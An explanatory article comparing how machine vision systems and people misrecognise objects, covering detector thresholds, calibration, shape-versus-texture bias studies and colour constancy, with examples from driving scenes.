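# Recognition errors in machine vision and in people, and what they mean for the safe use of AI in decisions

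## How machines and people recognise objects

Object recognition means working out what things are in a scene, and where they are, from the light that reaches an eye or a camera. People do it all day without effort. Computers did it poorly until the 2010s. Smithsonian magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition* puts their success rate at about 60 percent fifteen years ago and near 90 percent now. A major step came in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, the field's standard test, by a large margin. AlexNet was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which it learns from examples during training.

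Engineers now connect object-recognition programs to car brakes and school security cameras, so a recognition error can stop a car or send police to a school. The people who drive those cars and watch those cameras also misrecognise things, often different things and for different reasons. Following one picture through the whole process, first in a machine and then in a person, helps show where the errors come from.

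### A street image in a machine

A camera behind a car's windscreen might record an ordinary street in daylight, with a parked van on the right, a cyclist thirty metres ahead, several people on foot, and a bus shelter with an advertisement showing a life-size man in a suit.

The lens focuses light on a sensor, whose cells measure how much red, green and blue light falls on them. This produces a grid of numbers, about 2.4 million for an image of 896 × 896 pixels. Nothing in the grid marks where the cyclist ends and the road begins. The network turns these numbers, layer by layer, into features, which are measurements of patterns that proved useful in training. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations such as a spoked circle or a pair of legs. During training, software compared the network's output with labels that people had attached to many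 images and adjusted the weights to shrink the difference, so no programmer had to write a rule for bicycles.

A classifier assigns an image, or part of one, to a category such as "bicycle". Its last layer produces a raw score for every category on a fixed list, and a function called softmax commonly converts these into confidence scores. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. If the list contains only bicycle, motorcycle and pedestrian, and the part of an image showing a cyclist gets raw scores of 3, 2 and 1, the confidence scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), such scores satisfy the basic axioms of probability but are not guaranteed to match how often the network is right. They also sum to one whatever the image shows, so if the list has no category for a mobility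 scooter, the confidence scores for a picture of one are still divided among bicycle, motorcycle and pedestrian.

A detector does more than a classifier by finding the objects in an image and giving each one a position (usually a rectangular box), a category and a confidence score. One image can yield hundreds of detections (*Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, 2026). Software then discards boxes that seem to duplicate another, along with every detection that scores below a threshold. In a simple design, only the remaining detections reach the planner, the part of an automated vehicle that chooses its path and speed.

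### Three families of model

Convolutional neural networks, such as AlexNet, slide small filters across an image. Each filter covers a few pixels at a time and applies the same weights everywhere, so a wheel at the left edge produces much the same response as a wheel in the middle. Later layers combine neighbouring responses, so each feature draws on a larger area of the image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues describe this reliance on neighbourhoods and the equal treatment of every position as assumptions built into each layer, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). In practice, the equal treatment of positions holds only roughly. Smithsonian magazine reports that in 2019 Yair Weiss and Aharon Azulay moved every pixel slightly to one side and found that a network could no longer identify otters, aeroplanes and binoculars.

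A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the street image becomes 56 rows of 56, or 3,136 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and then compares every patch with every other one, in every layer. A patch with a piece of wheel can therefore influence the treatment of a patch with a helmet from the very first layer, however far apart they lie. The price is that the network has to learn from data how the parts of an image relate in space. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers fell a few percentage points behind comparable convolutional networks after training on mid-sized collections such as ImageNet, with its 1.3 million images, and matched or beat them after training on 14 to 300 million. (How far either family goes by shape when shape and texture conflict, its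 shape bias, is a separate matter.)

A vision-language model learns from images and text together, and it answers in words rather than picking from a list as a classifier does. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design with three parts. A vision encoder, which is a transformer, turns the image into features. A small network called the merger condenses each 2 × 2 block of features into one "visual token". A large language model then processes these tokens and the user's question. The 896-pixel image becomes 784 visual tokens, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Training adjusts only the merger at first, then all three parts. Many current encoders derive from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text and introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Some early systems used a detector's boxes instead of patches.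 This gives fewer tokens, each for a likely object, but Vo warns in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) that this approach may miss the wider scene.

A vision-language model can give more detail than a label ("a cyclist is passing a parked van"), but it may not give a confidence score for each object. For this reason, the standard detection measure did not directly apply in *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026). Without these scores, an engineer also has no obvious threshold to adjust.

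### The same street in a person

A camera sensor samples the whole frame on an even grid, but a driver sees sharply only in the central two degrees of the visual field, according to *Field of Attention for Instantaneous Object Recognition*. At thirty metres, that is a circle about a metre across, enough to take in a cyclist and little else. Outside that circle, vision loses more than sharpness. Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020), in *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, explain that peripheral vision lacks detail about the shape and position of individual objects, and that objects close together there make one another harder to recognise, an effect called crowding. A child at the edge of the driver's view is therefore harder to recognise among parked bicycles than alone.

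The driver makes up for this by shifting their gaze three to four times a second (*Familiar objects benefit more from transsaccadic feature predictions*). *Gaze Strategies in Driving* reports that most glances land where the car will be in about two seconds, with quick checks of the mirrors, the nearer road and the scenery. At 50 km/h, that point is 28 metres ahead. The driver may never look directly at the people on the pavement but can still notice them. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* cites an experiment in which drivers responded to a hazard before their eyes reached it. Peripheral vision is coarse, though. *Where's Waldo?* recounts a study by Thorpe and colleagues in which people could tell that a picture flashed off to the side contained an animal but could not name the animal.

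*How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) estimates that people retain only about three or four objects, in compressed form, from one glance to the next. In the experiments it reviews, observers often failed to notice large changes to a scene during an eye movement, even when told to watch for them. Yet the scene feels sharp and complete to its edges, so even an attentive driver gets little warning of what the last few glances left out.

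As a cyclist rides away, the image on a driver's retina shrinks, but the driver still sees a person of steady size. Psychologists call this constancy. It also applies to colour, so a red coat still looks red when its wearer walks into shadow. *Is artists' perception more veridical?* attributes size constancy to a correction for perceived distance, and the correction is only as good as the distance estimate. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, as *Size and shape constancy in consumer virtual reality* explains. Images from a single camera have the same ambiguity.

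People also use memory and an object's surroundings to recognise it. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object in one word. When the picture contained only the object, about one degree of visual angle wide, people named 14 percent correctly. Showing the full scene multiplied that figure by 4.7. For objects eight times as wide, people named 67 percent correctly without the scene, and adding it multiplied the figure by only 1.1. So context matters most for the small and distant objects that a driver most needs to recognise early. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, note that later researchers had trouble replicating early experiments with line drawings, so the older literature calls for some caution.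 Neural networks also learn to use context, because objects such as cars appear together with roads in their training images, and Zhang and colleagues show several networks mislabelling objects in unfamiliar settings.

### Four kinds of error

A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report something that is there. A driver who pulls out in front of a motorcycle because the road looked empty has missed it. A detector misses a pedestrian half hidden behind a van if it reports no box for her visible half.

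A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of something that is not there. For example, a person at night might mistake a dressing gown on a door for an intruder, and a machine vision system might mistake a man in a street advertisement for a pedestrian.

Sometimes people and machines detect a real object but put it in the wrong category. People wave at strangers they mistake for friends. A detector may label a cyclist as a pedestrian, and a planner that relies on the label will then predict that the cyclist will move at walking speed.

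The last kind of error concerns position or motion. A passenger in a stationary train feels it move when the train on the next track pulls out. A detector may place the cyclist in the wrong lane, or the tracking software may get the cyclist's direction of travel wrong.

Researchers who score detectors need precise boundaries between types of error. In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) measure overlap as the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if its category is right and its overlap with the real object exceeds 0.5. If the category is right but the overlap is between 0.1 and 0.5, it is a position error. If its overlap with every object is below 0.1, it is a false alarm on background. The paper also counts duplicates, and boxes that are wrong in both category and position. The 0.5 threshold is generous, since a box of exactly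 the right size can sit almost a third of its width to one side and still pass. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that is nearly 60 centimetres. A wrong category can also count twice, so a bicycle labelled as a pedestrian can be both a false alarm for "pedestrian" and a miss for "bicycle".

### Moving the threshold

A detector in use needs a fixed threshold. Kuzucu and colleagues, cited in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), observe that common evaluations set it at values such as 0.3 or 0.5. To see how much the choice matters, suppose seven pedestrians are on the street and the detector produces ten detections labelled "pedestrian".

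| Score | What is really there | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Woman on the crossing | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.93 | Man on the pavement | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.88 | Man in the advertisement | – | false alarm | false alarm |
| 0.81 | Father with a pram | miss | correct | correct |
| 0.66 | Woman in the shade | miss | correct | correct |
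| 0.58 | Shop-window dummy | – | false alarm | false alarm |
| 0.47 | Woman half behind the van | miss | miss | correct |
| 0.36 | Litter bin | – | – | false alarm |
| 0.31 | Child between parked cars | miss | miss | correct |
| 0.12 | Tree trunk | – | – | – |
| none | Man in a dark doorway | miss | miss | miss |
| **Total** | | **5 misses, 0 false alarms** | **3 misses, 2 false alarms** | **1 miss, 3 false alarms** |

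Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it reports. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raises recall from 29 percent (two of seven objects) to 86 percent, but reduces precision from 100 percent to 67 percent. The better setting depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

No threshold gives a fully correct result here. The advertisement scores higher than four real people, including the father with the pram, so any threshold low enough to include him also includes the advertisement. The system did not detect the man in the doorway, so lowering the threshold to zero would not add him.

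### What scores leave out

The advertisement's score of 0.88 would be less troubling if everyone interpreted it correctly. A detector is calibrated when its scores match its success rate, so that about 80 percent of detections with a score of 0.8 are right. The other 20 percent or so are wrong, and they can't be identified from the score.

Many models are not calibrated to begin with. Early studies found networks overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found newer classifiers underconfident on familiar images. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2 percent of ImageNet images, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An older vision transformer was right on 81.8 percent, with a gap of 3.8 points. A simple correction that rescales the raw scores cut ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points.

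Problems arise with images that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those a model was trained on, such as foggy scenes for a model trained on sunny ones. Hekler and colleagues tested the classifiers on 19 types of image corruption at five levels of severity. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy. This improved the newer models' calibration by partly offsetting their initial underconfidence. But for one of them, EVA, at the two most severe levels, every correction fitted on familiar images made calibration worse than no correction. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a correction fitted on familiar images will work on unfamiliar ones.

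*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes detectors giving high confidence scores to wrong detections and low scores to correct ones on unfamiliar data. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on another. At the chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Confidence scores are least able to flag missed objects because standard detectors give no probability that a region is empty, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out. If a detector misses the only person on the road, the planning software receives the same empty list as it would for a clear road.

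Overall scores on a test set can also hide which types of error a system makes and whom they affect. The usual score for detectors, mean average precision, combines precision and recall across all thresholds and then averages over categories. Bolya and colleagues object that this mixes types of error whose importance depends on the use: a doctor can correct the outline of a tumour by hand if the detector has found it, while a robot's grip may fail if the bounding box is slightly misplaced. Similarly, two classifiers can each get 950 of 1,000 test images right when one fails on 50 images of litter bins and lamp posts and the other's 50 failures include every wheelchair user in the set.

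Test images also tend to resemble the training images, so a good result is weak evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar ones. In 2017, students at MIT added noise too faint to see to a photograph of a cat, and Google's InceptionV3 classifier labelled it guacamole. Test labels contain errors too, so some of the mistakes counted against a detector may have been made by the people who labelled the images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) examines label errors and annotation uncertainty in detection benchmarks, and evaluates detectors on three widely used benchmarks, COCO, Pascal VOC and KITTI.

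## Errors from shape and texture

A test score shows how many answers were correct, but not what in the image produced them. A network might label a photograph "cat" because of the outline of the ears and back, because of the fur, or because of the sofa underneath, and in most photographs all three lead to the same answer. Shape here means an object's contours, both its outer edge and the edges inside it. Texture means a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur, brickwork or scales. Shape and texture can suggest different answers when a car is covered in a printed wrap or a lion is carved from stone.

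For years, a common view was that networks recognised objects by shape, combining edges into wheels and wheels into cars. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs could explain human shape judgments on several sets of images where earlier models had mostly failed. However, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, the networks in that research classified only about 40 percent of silhouettes correctly.

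### A cat in elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the cue-conflict test, which uses images whose shape and texture come from different objects. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.) One such image combines a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin. Software adjusts the pixels of a new image until a network's measurements of its layout resemble those of the cat photograph and the statistics of its surface pattern resemble those of the skin. The new image shows a cat with grey wrinkles instead of fur. An observer who answers "cat" has relied on shape, and one who answers "elephant" has relied on texture.

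ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labeled the image of plain elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81 percent confidence and the ordinary cat "tabby cat" with 71 percent. It labeled the hybrid of the two "Indian elephant" with 64 percent confidence. Its next two guesses for the hybrid were a lemur and a black swan, and the three guesses together left almost no confidence for any kind of cat.

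The researchers made 1,280 hybrids covering 16 everyday categories, from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each hybrid for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories onto the same 16.

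Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and line drawings, which are simpler than the hybrids. The networks did much worse on them than people did, but this could have been only because the networks had never seen such pictures in training. That is less of a concern with the hybrids, which look more like photographs.

The test produces a single number:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

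Suppose a network classifies 200 hybrid images. It assigns 30 to their shape category, 90 to their texture category and 80 to other categories. Its shape bias is 30 ÷ (30 + 90), or 0.25. The formula leaves out the other 80 images, so a much worse network that assigned 3 images by shape, 9 by texture and 188 to other categories would also score 0.25.

People scored about 0.96, while AlexNet scored 0.43, GoogLeNet 0.31, ResNet-50 0.22 and VGG-16 0.17. In a footnote that later became important, Geirhos and colleagues added that a substantial fraction of the hybrids seemed hard for both people and networks.

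Researchers suspected that networks rely on texture because it is often enough to succeed at the training task. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 whose features each cover only a small patch of the image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show the shape of a cat, a BagNet still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 93 percent for the unrestricted network.

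To remove the shortcut, the researchers repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that fur no longer signalled a cat. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 0.81 but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76 percent to 60 percent. Training on both kinds of picture, then on ordinary ones alone, raised accuracy to just under 77 percent. An object detector built on that last network scored 75.1 in mean average precision on the Pascal VOC benchmark, compared with 70.7 with the original network.

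### Removing one cue at a time

A hybrid makes the network choose between shape and texture, but the network may still be able to use the cue it doesn't choose. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise this objection and three practical ones in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture sources also carried colour and pieces of shape, so a hybrid with "chair texture" can contain recognisable bits of chair. The software spread the texture over the background as well, so the cat-elephant hybrid contained more elephant than cat. The icons that people clicked showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

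An independent study supports the background objection. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background of the hybrids and retested 86 models. Shape bias rose consistently, though the models had not changed. The increase was about as large as that from training on repainted images.

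Burgert and colleagues avoided the forced choice by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt its overall shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as a wheel or an ear. They used a filter to smooth away texture while keeping most edges, and converted the photographs to greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

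| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

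A network that recognised things by texture alone should stay accurate when the squares are shuffled, because every square keeps its texture. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28 percent of its accuracy under the finer shuffle, so it must have needed shapes larger than a square. The same design with a modern training recipe kept 62 percent, which means much of the weakness came from training. CLIP came within about three percentage points of people in every column.

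The study's title still claims more than its numbers support. When texture was smoothed, people lost about 2 percent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 percent. That network therefore relied on texture more than people do, although it relied even more on local shape. There is also some doubt about what the shuffling measured, because it leaves block-like seams that ordinary photographs don't have. Some modern training methods also cut pieces out of images, which may have helped certain networks handle the shuffled images.

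Reliance on texture is not always a fault. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture substantially worsened its performance on every collection they tried. A field or a housing estate seen from above is largely a repeating pattern. With medical images, colour mattered more.

### How readable the hybrids are

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked whether people can recognise both cues in a hybrid. Each of 88 people classified 100 images, half by shape and half by texture. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. For the hybrids, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture.

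The low figure for texture is a reason to doubt the human score of 0.96. People are unlikely to choose a texture they can't recognize, so part of their apparent preference for shape may come from difficulty recognizing the textures.

The scoring of the networks has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose first three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog. If "rabbit" isn't among the permitted answers, the test records "cat", and the network gets credit for a shape it ranked second. Across the convolutional networks they tested, average accuracy on the hybrids was 4 percent for shape and 21 percent for texture when every category was allowed, and 20 and 30 percent when the categories were restricted. The shape-bias score therefore rose from 0.16 to 0.40 with the same networks and images.

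Their main objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so a model that names 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that names 80 percent and 20 percent. A model can also raise its score by getting worse at texture. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny deliberate changes to an image, raised shape preference on the hybrids more than methods designed to do so. But it did not improve the use of either cue on the replacement test that Kim and colleagues built.

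That test, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 pictures from 20 categories, ten recognisable mainly by shape (such as clocks and hourglasses) and ten mainly by texture (such as strawberries and brain coral). Human agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. A model gets 1 point if it ranks the right category first, ½ if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The average for each cue measures how well the model uses that cue, and comparing the two averages gives the preference score.

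By this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, which is effectively no preference. Measured with the hybrids, it is 0.77. The two tests measure somewhat different things, however. REFINED-BIAS compares how well a network recognises a clock from its shape with how well it recognises coral from its surface, but it never shows conflicting shape and texture in one picture. A network could do equally well at both kinds of recognition and still classify a hybrid by its elephant skin rather than its shape.

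It is still true that older networks trained on ImageNet usually name the texture when the test sets it against shape. But the gap between 0.22 and 0.96 doesn't measure how much worse they are at seeing shape, and an engineer shouldn't choose a model on that score alone. The newer data also support some of the ideas behind the test. Training methods meant to promote shape did promote it, and the versions of ResNet-50 that made better use of both cues were more accurate on ImageNet.

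Kim and colleagues also found a clear preference for shape in large CLIP-type models. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) used the original hybrids to follow one such model through its training. The model's texture bias was strong at first and fell steadily afterwards.

### Contours and the arrangement of parts

All these tests treat shape as one thing, but it has at least two components. One is local contours, such as the curve of a bicycle's tyre or the bend of its handlebar. Another is the arrangement of the parts, which psychologists call configural shape. A bicycle has two wheels in line with a frame between them. A heap of bicycle parts has the same local contours but not that arrangement.

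In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues showed networks glass ornaments, which people readily recognise as animals or objects, and the networks classified them poorly. The networks did better on silhouettes, though still far worse than people, and could not classify plain outline drawings at all. The researchers think these networks probably have no step that separates an object from its background, so in a normal photograph the edge of a shadow or a stripe on a shirt counts for as much as the edge of the person. On this account, silhouettes are easier because they contain only the outer contour.

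In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested whether recognition depends on how the parts of a shape are arranged. They cut an animal's silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces, so that the head might face left while the feet faced right. These images, which they called Frankensteins, kept almost all of the outline but changed its arrangement. People relied on the arrangement to recognise the animals, but the networks did not. According to SciTechDaily, changes intended to make the networks more brain-like did not fix this. No network could accurately predict people's answers image by image. In York University's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022), Elder warned that such shortcuts in recognition could be dangerous in real use.

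Doshi and colleagues point out that this method has limits, because flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing and a black silhouette can hide small differences in arrangement. They built a stricter test from visual anagrams. Each anagram is a set of 16 square tiles, made with an image generator, that shows one animal in one layout and a different one in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so counting local features can't distinguish them.

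A model passes a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. Doshi and colleagues tested their 86 models on 72 pairs, and the scores varied widely. ResNet-50 passed 17 percent of the pairs and an ordinary vision transformer passed 24 percent. SigLIP, a transformer of the same type trained on images paired with text, passed 78 percent. The two transformers had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76 and 75 percent, so the standard score did not predict this difference. The best models approached the human score.

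Networks are unlikely to pass by using the seams where tiles meet, because BagNets, which process only small patches and so could use seams but not layout, passed at most 5.5 percent. The researchers also tested DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that passed 61 percent, by restricting one layer at a time so that each image patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this severely reduced the score. Restricting the exchange to more distant patches did little or no harm. The ability therefore seems to depend on connecting far-apart parts of the picture about halfway through the network.

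Shape bias predicts this ability only moderately, accounting for about 41 percent of the variation in anagram scores across the 86 models. Training on repainted images raised shape bias a great deal but barely changed the anagram score. The anagram score also predicted better how much a model relies on the object rather than the background, with a correlation of 0.76, against 0.32 for shape bias.

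Baker and Elder's conclusion thus describes the convolutional networks of its time better than it describes today's strongest models. However, the anagrams are paintings of nine kinds of animal and do not test how well a model recognizes street scenes. A given product also may not use one of the strong models. MobileNetV3, a network small enough for devices with little computing power, kept only 22 percent of its accuracy under the finer shuffle in the study by Burgert and colleagues. A buyer who reads that "AI vision" now handles shape almost as people do would still need to ask which network the camera uses.

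### Training on an infant's view

Babies first see with blurred vision, weak contrast and little colour, while networks normally train on sharp images from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether networks benefit from starting with similarly poor vision. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and degraded the training images to match, with each pass through the images representing a set number of months.

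As the simulated child grows, the software blurs the training images less and adds more colour. At 30 percent colour sensitivity, an image is a mixture of 70 percent greyscale and 30 percent full colour. To simulate contrast sensitivity, the software splits each image into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and deletes any that are too faint for a viewer of that age to see. The cut-off falls as training goes on, so fainter patterns remain. All the tests use sharp images.

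With standard training on 280,000 images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.32. One version of the developmental scheme, chosen for its shape bias, raised this to 0.94, close to the adult human figure. Lu and colleagues found a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy. A balanced version reached 0.82 and lost about 4.9 percent in accuracy, while a third reached 0.73 with accuracy similar to standard training. On a larger collection of 1.5 million images, the third version had 65 percent accuracy and a shape bias of 0.70, compared with 63 percent and 0.34 for standard training.

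Blur, which earlier researchers had concentrated on, raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41 on its own, while the contrast schedule alone raised it to 0.73. Lu and colleagues explain that strong patterns of light and dark mostly carry an object's overall structure, while faint ones mostly carry surface texture. Deleting the faint ones early in training therefore leaves the network little but structure to learn from. The order also matters, since showing the same degraded images in random order produced a lower shape bias.

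These figures all come from the cue-conflict hybrids and share their problems. A second test provides better evidence. It uses 6,874 images in which a shape, such as a bicycle or a teapot, is hidden in the layout of a scene, such as a forest or a market. The standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 9 percent of the images, and a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images did so in 14 percent, despite its high shape bias. The developmental network with the strongest shape bias did much better but still identified only 36 percent.

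The same network also beat several large vision-language models, including GPT-4o at 15 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21 percent. This comparison is weaker, partly because newer models have since replaced those two models. Also, in the prompt they print, Lu and colleagues ask only for one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a model that named the scene gave a reasonable answer.

A safety engineer can most easily justify the variant that doesn't reduce accuracy, because an average accuracy loss of 4.9 percent could come mainly from more errors in recognizing pedestrians.

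### When people misread a shape

People use shape much better than the older networks do, but they depend on it and make mistakes when the outline is missing or misleading. Even in the study by Burgert and colleagues, people lost almost a quarter of their accuracy under the finer shuffle.

An unusual viewpoint can remove the most informative part of an outline. From the side, a bicycle is about 1.7 metres long and shows two large circles. From directly behind, it is about as wide as its handlebars, perhaps 60 centimetres, and the wheels overlap in a single upright bar no thicker than a tyre. A driver catching up with a cyclist therefore sees mostly a person's back, which at a distance can pass for someone on foot. A person lying in the road with their feet towards the car shows almost none of the usual upright outline. People recognise familiar objects from many angles, but they tend to be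 slower and less accurate from angles they rarely see.

Partial occlusion, where one object hides part of another, creates a different problem. A lamp post can split the image of a cyclist in two, and the driver has to join the pieces. Elder, quoted by SciTechDaily, says the brain must group such fragments correctly to work out what and where the objects are. He adds that a traffic system that can perceive only separate fragments would fail at this. People usually join the pieces correctly without noticing, but they can also join pieces that don't belong together. If one pedestrian's legs show beneath a van and another's head shows above it, a driver may count one person and stop looking for the second. The shuffling experiments don't measure this kind of error, because they move parts of an object without hiding any.

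Silhouettes are easy to misread because two different objects can have the same outline. Against a low sun or a bright window, only a figure's outer edge is visible. Someone facing the road can then look identical to someone facing away from it, although only one of them can see an approaching car. A phone in a raised hand can have the same outline as a small pistol. The viewer often feels no doubt in these cases, because people see one object at a time, as they do with the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Someone who mistakes a dressing gown on a door for an intruder sees an intruder until something corrects the mistake.

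People usually correct these errors by looking again or stepping to one side, which the experiments deliberately prevented by limiting viewing to 200 or 300 milliseconds. A driver may not have time either, since a car at 50 km/h covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds. Better use of shape won't help a driver or a detector reject the man in the bus-shelter advertisement, because he has a person's outline and arrangement of parts, as well as the texture of real cloth. Movement can reveal that he is a flat picture, because his shoulders don't shift relative to each other as the car passes, as a real person's would.

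## Errors from colour and lighting

An object keeps its outline when the street lamps come on, but the colour that a camera records for it changes. That colour depends on the illumination, which is the light falling on the object, and on the object's reflectance, which is the share of that light it sends back at each wavelength. *Spectral Sharpening of Color Sensors* writes the relation as

C(λ) = R(λ) × E(λ)

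where λ is the wavelength, E the illumination, R the reflectance and C the light that arrives at the eye or sensor. The eye's three kinds of cone cell, or a camera's three colour filters, then reduce C to three readings. White paper therefore gives reddish readings at sunset and bluish ones on a cloudy day.

A sensor records only the product of the light and the paint's reflectance, so one reading can't separate the two. The table below reduces each full spectrum to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and multiplies the light's number by the paint's for each colour.

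| Surface | Reflectance | Illumination | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| White van | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | orange: 1.00, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.54, 0.18 |
| Orange van | 0.90, 0.54, 0.18 | white: 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.54, 0.18 |
| Sand-coloured van | 0.90, 0.72, 0.36 | pale orange: 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.54, 0.18 |

All three vans produce the same pixel value. No amount of training would let a classifier distinguish them by that value alone, so it has to use the rest of the picture.

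Two surfaces with different colours under one light can look identical under another. Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues (2024), in *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?*, simulated such pairs under measured real-world lighting. In theory, tilting the surfaces was enough to tell most pairs apart, because real-world light varies with direction. A colour difference that is invisible in a still photograph of a car may therefore become visible when the car turns a corner.

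### How people correct for the light

To keep an object's colour looking constant (colour constancy), the visual system has to estimate the illumination and discount it, so that a white van still looks white at dusk. Researchers have identified three cues it uses: the colours next to the object, the brightest patch in view (probably white) and the average colour of the scene (probably grey).

Some camera software relies on the same assumptions. If the whole street averages 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, a "grey world" program treats the light as orange, in the proportions 1 : 0.6 : 0.2. Dividing the van's reading by those numbers gives 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, which is correct. But a brick wall that fills the frame in white light also has an orange average, so the program would turn the bricks grey.

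Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, measured how much people depend on each cue. Ten people in a virtual office and ten in a virtual landscape memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. They then spent a minute under coloured light and picked the same lizard out of five. Choosing the lizard with the same surface as the original scored 100, and choosing the one that sent the same light to the eye as the original had scored 0. The researchers also gave the task to a neural network that predicts surface colours. The table shows how many points people and the network each lost when one cue became misleading or uninformative.

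| Cue disrupted | People indoors | People outdoors | Network indoors | Network outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours next to the object | 24 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| Brightest patch | 8 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | 23 | 14 | 37 | 64 |
| Scene average, by recolouring the surroundings | 76 | 73 | 87 | 78 |

Recolouring the surroundings to counteract the light nearly destroyed colour constancy in both. The network also lost much of its constancy outdoors when objects were added, but this result is less reliable because the researchers found the network's scores unstable in that condition. They had also adjusted part of the network on undisturbed versions of these scenes, so its results may not carry over to other places.

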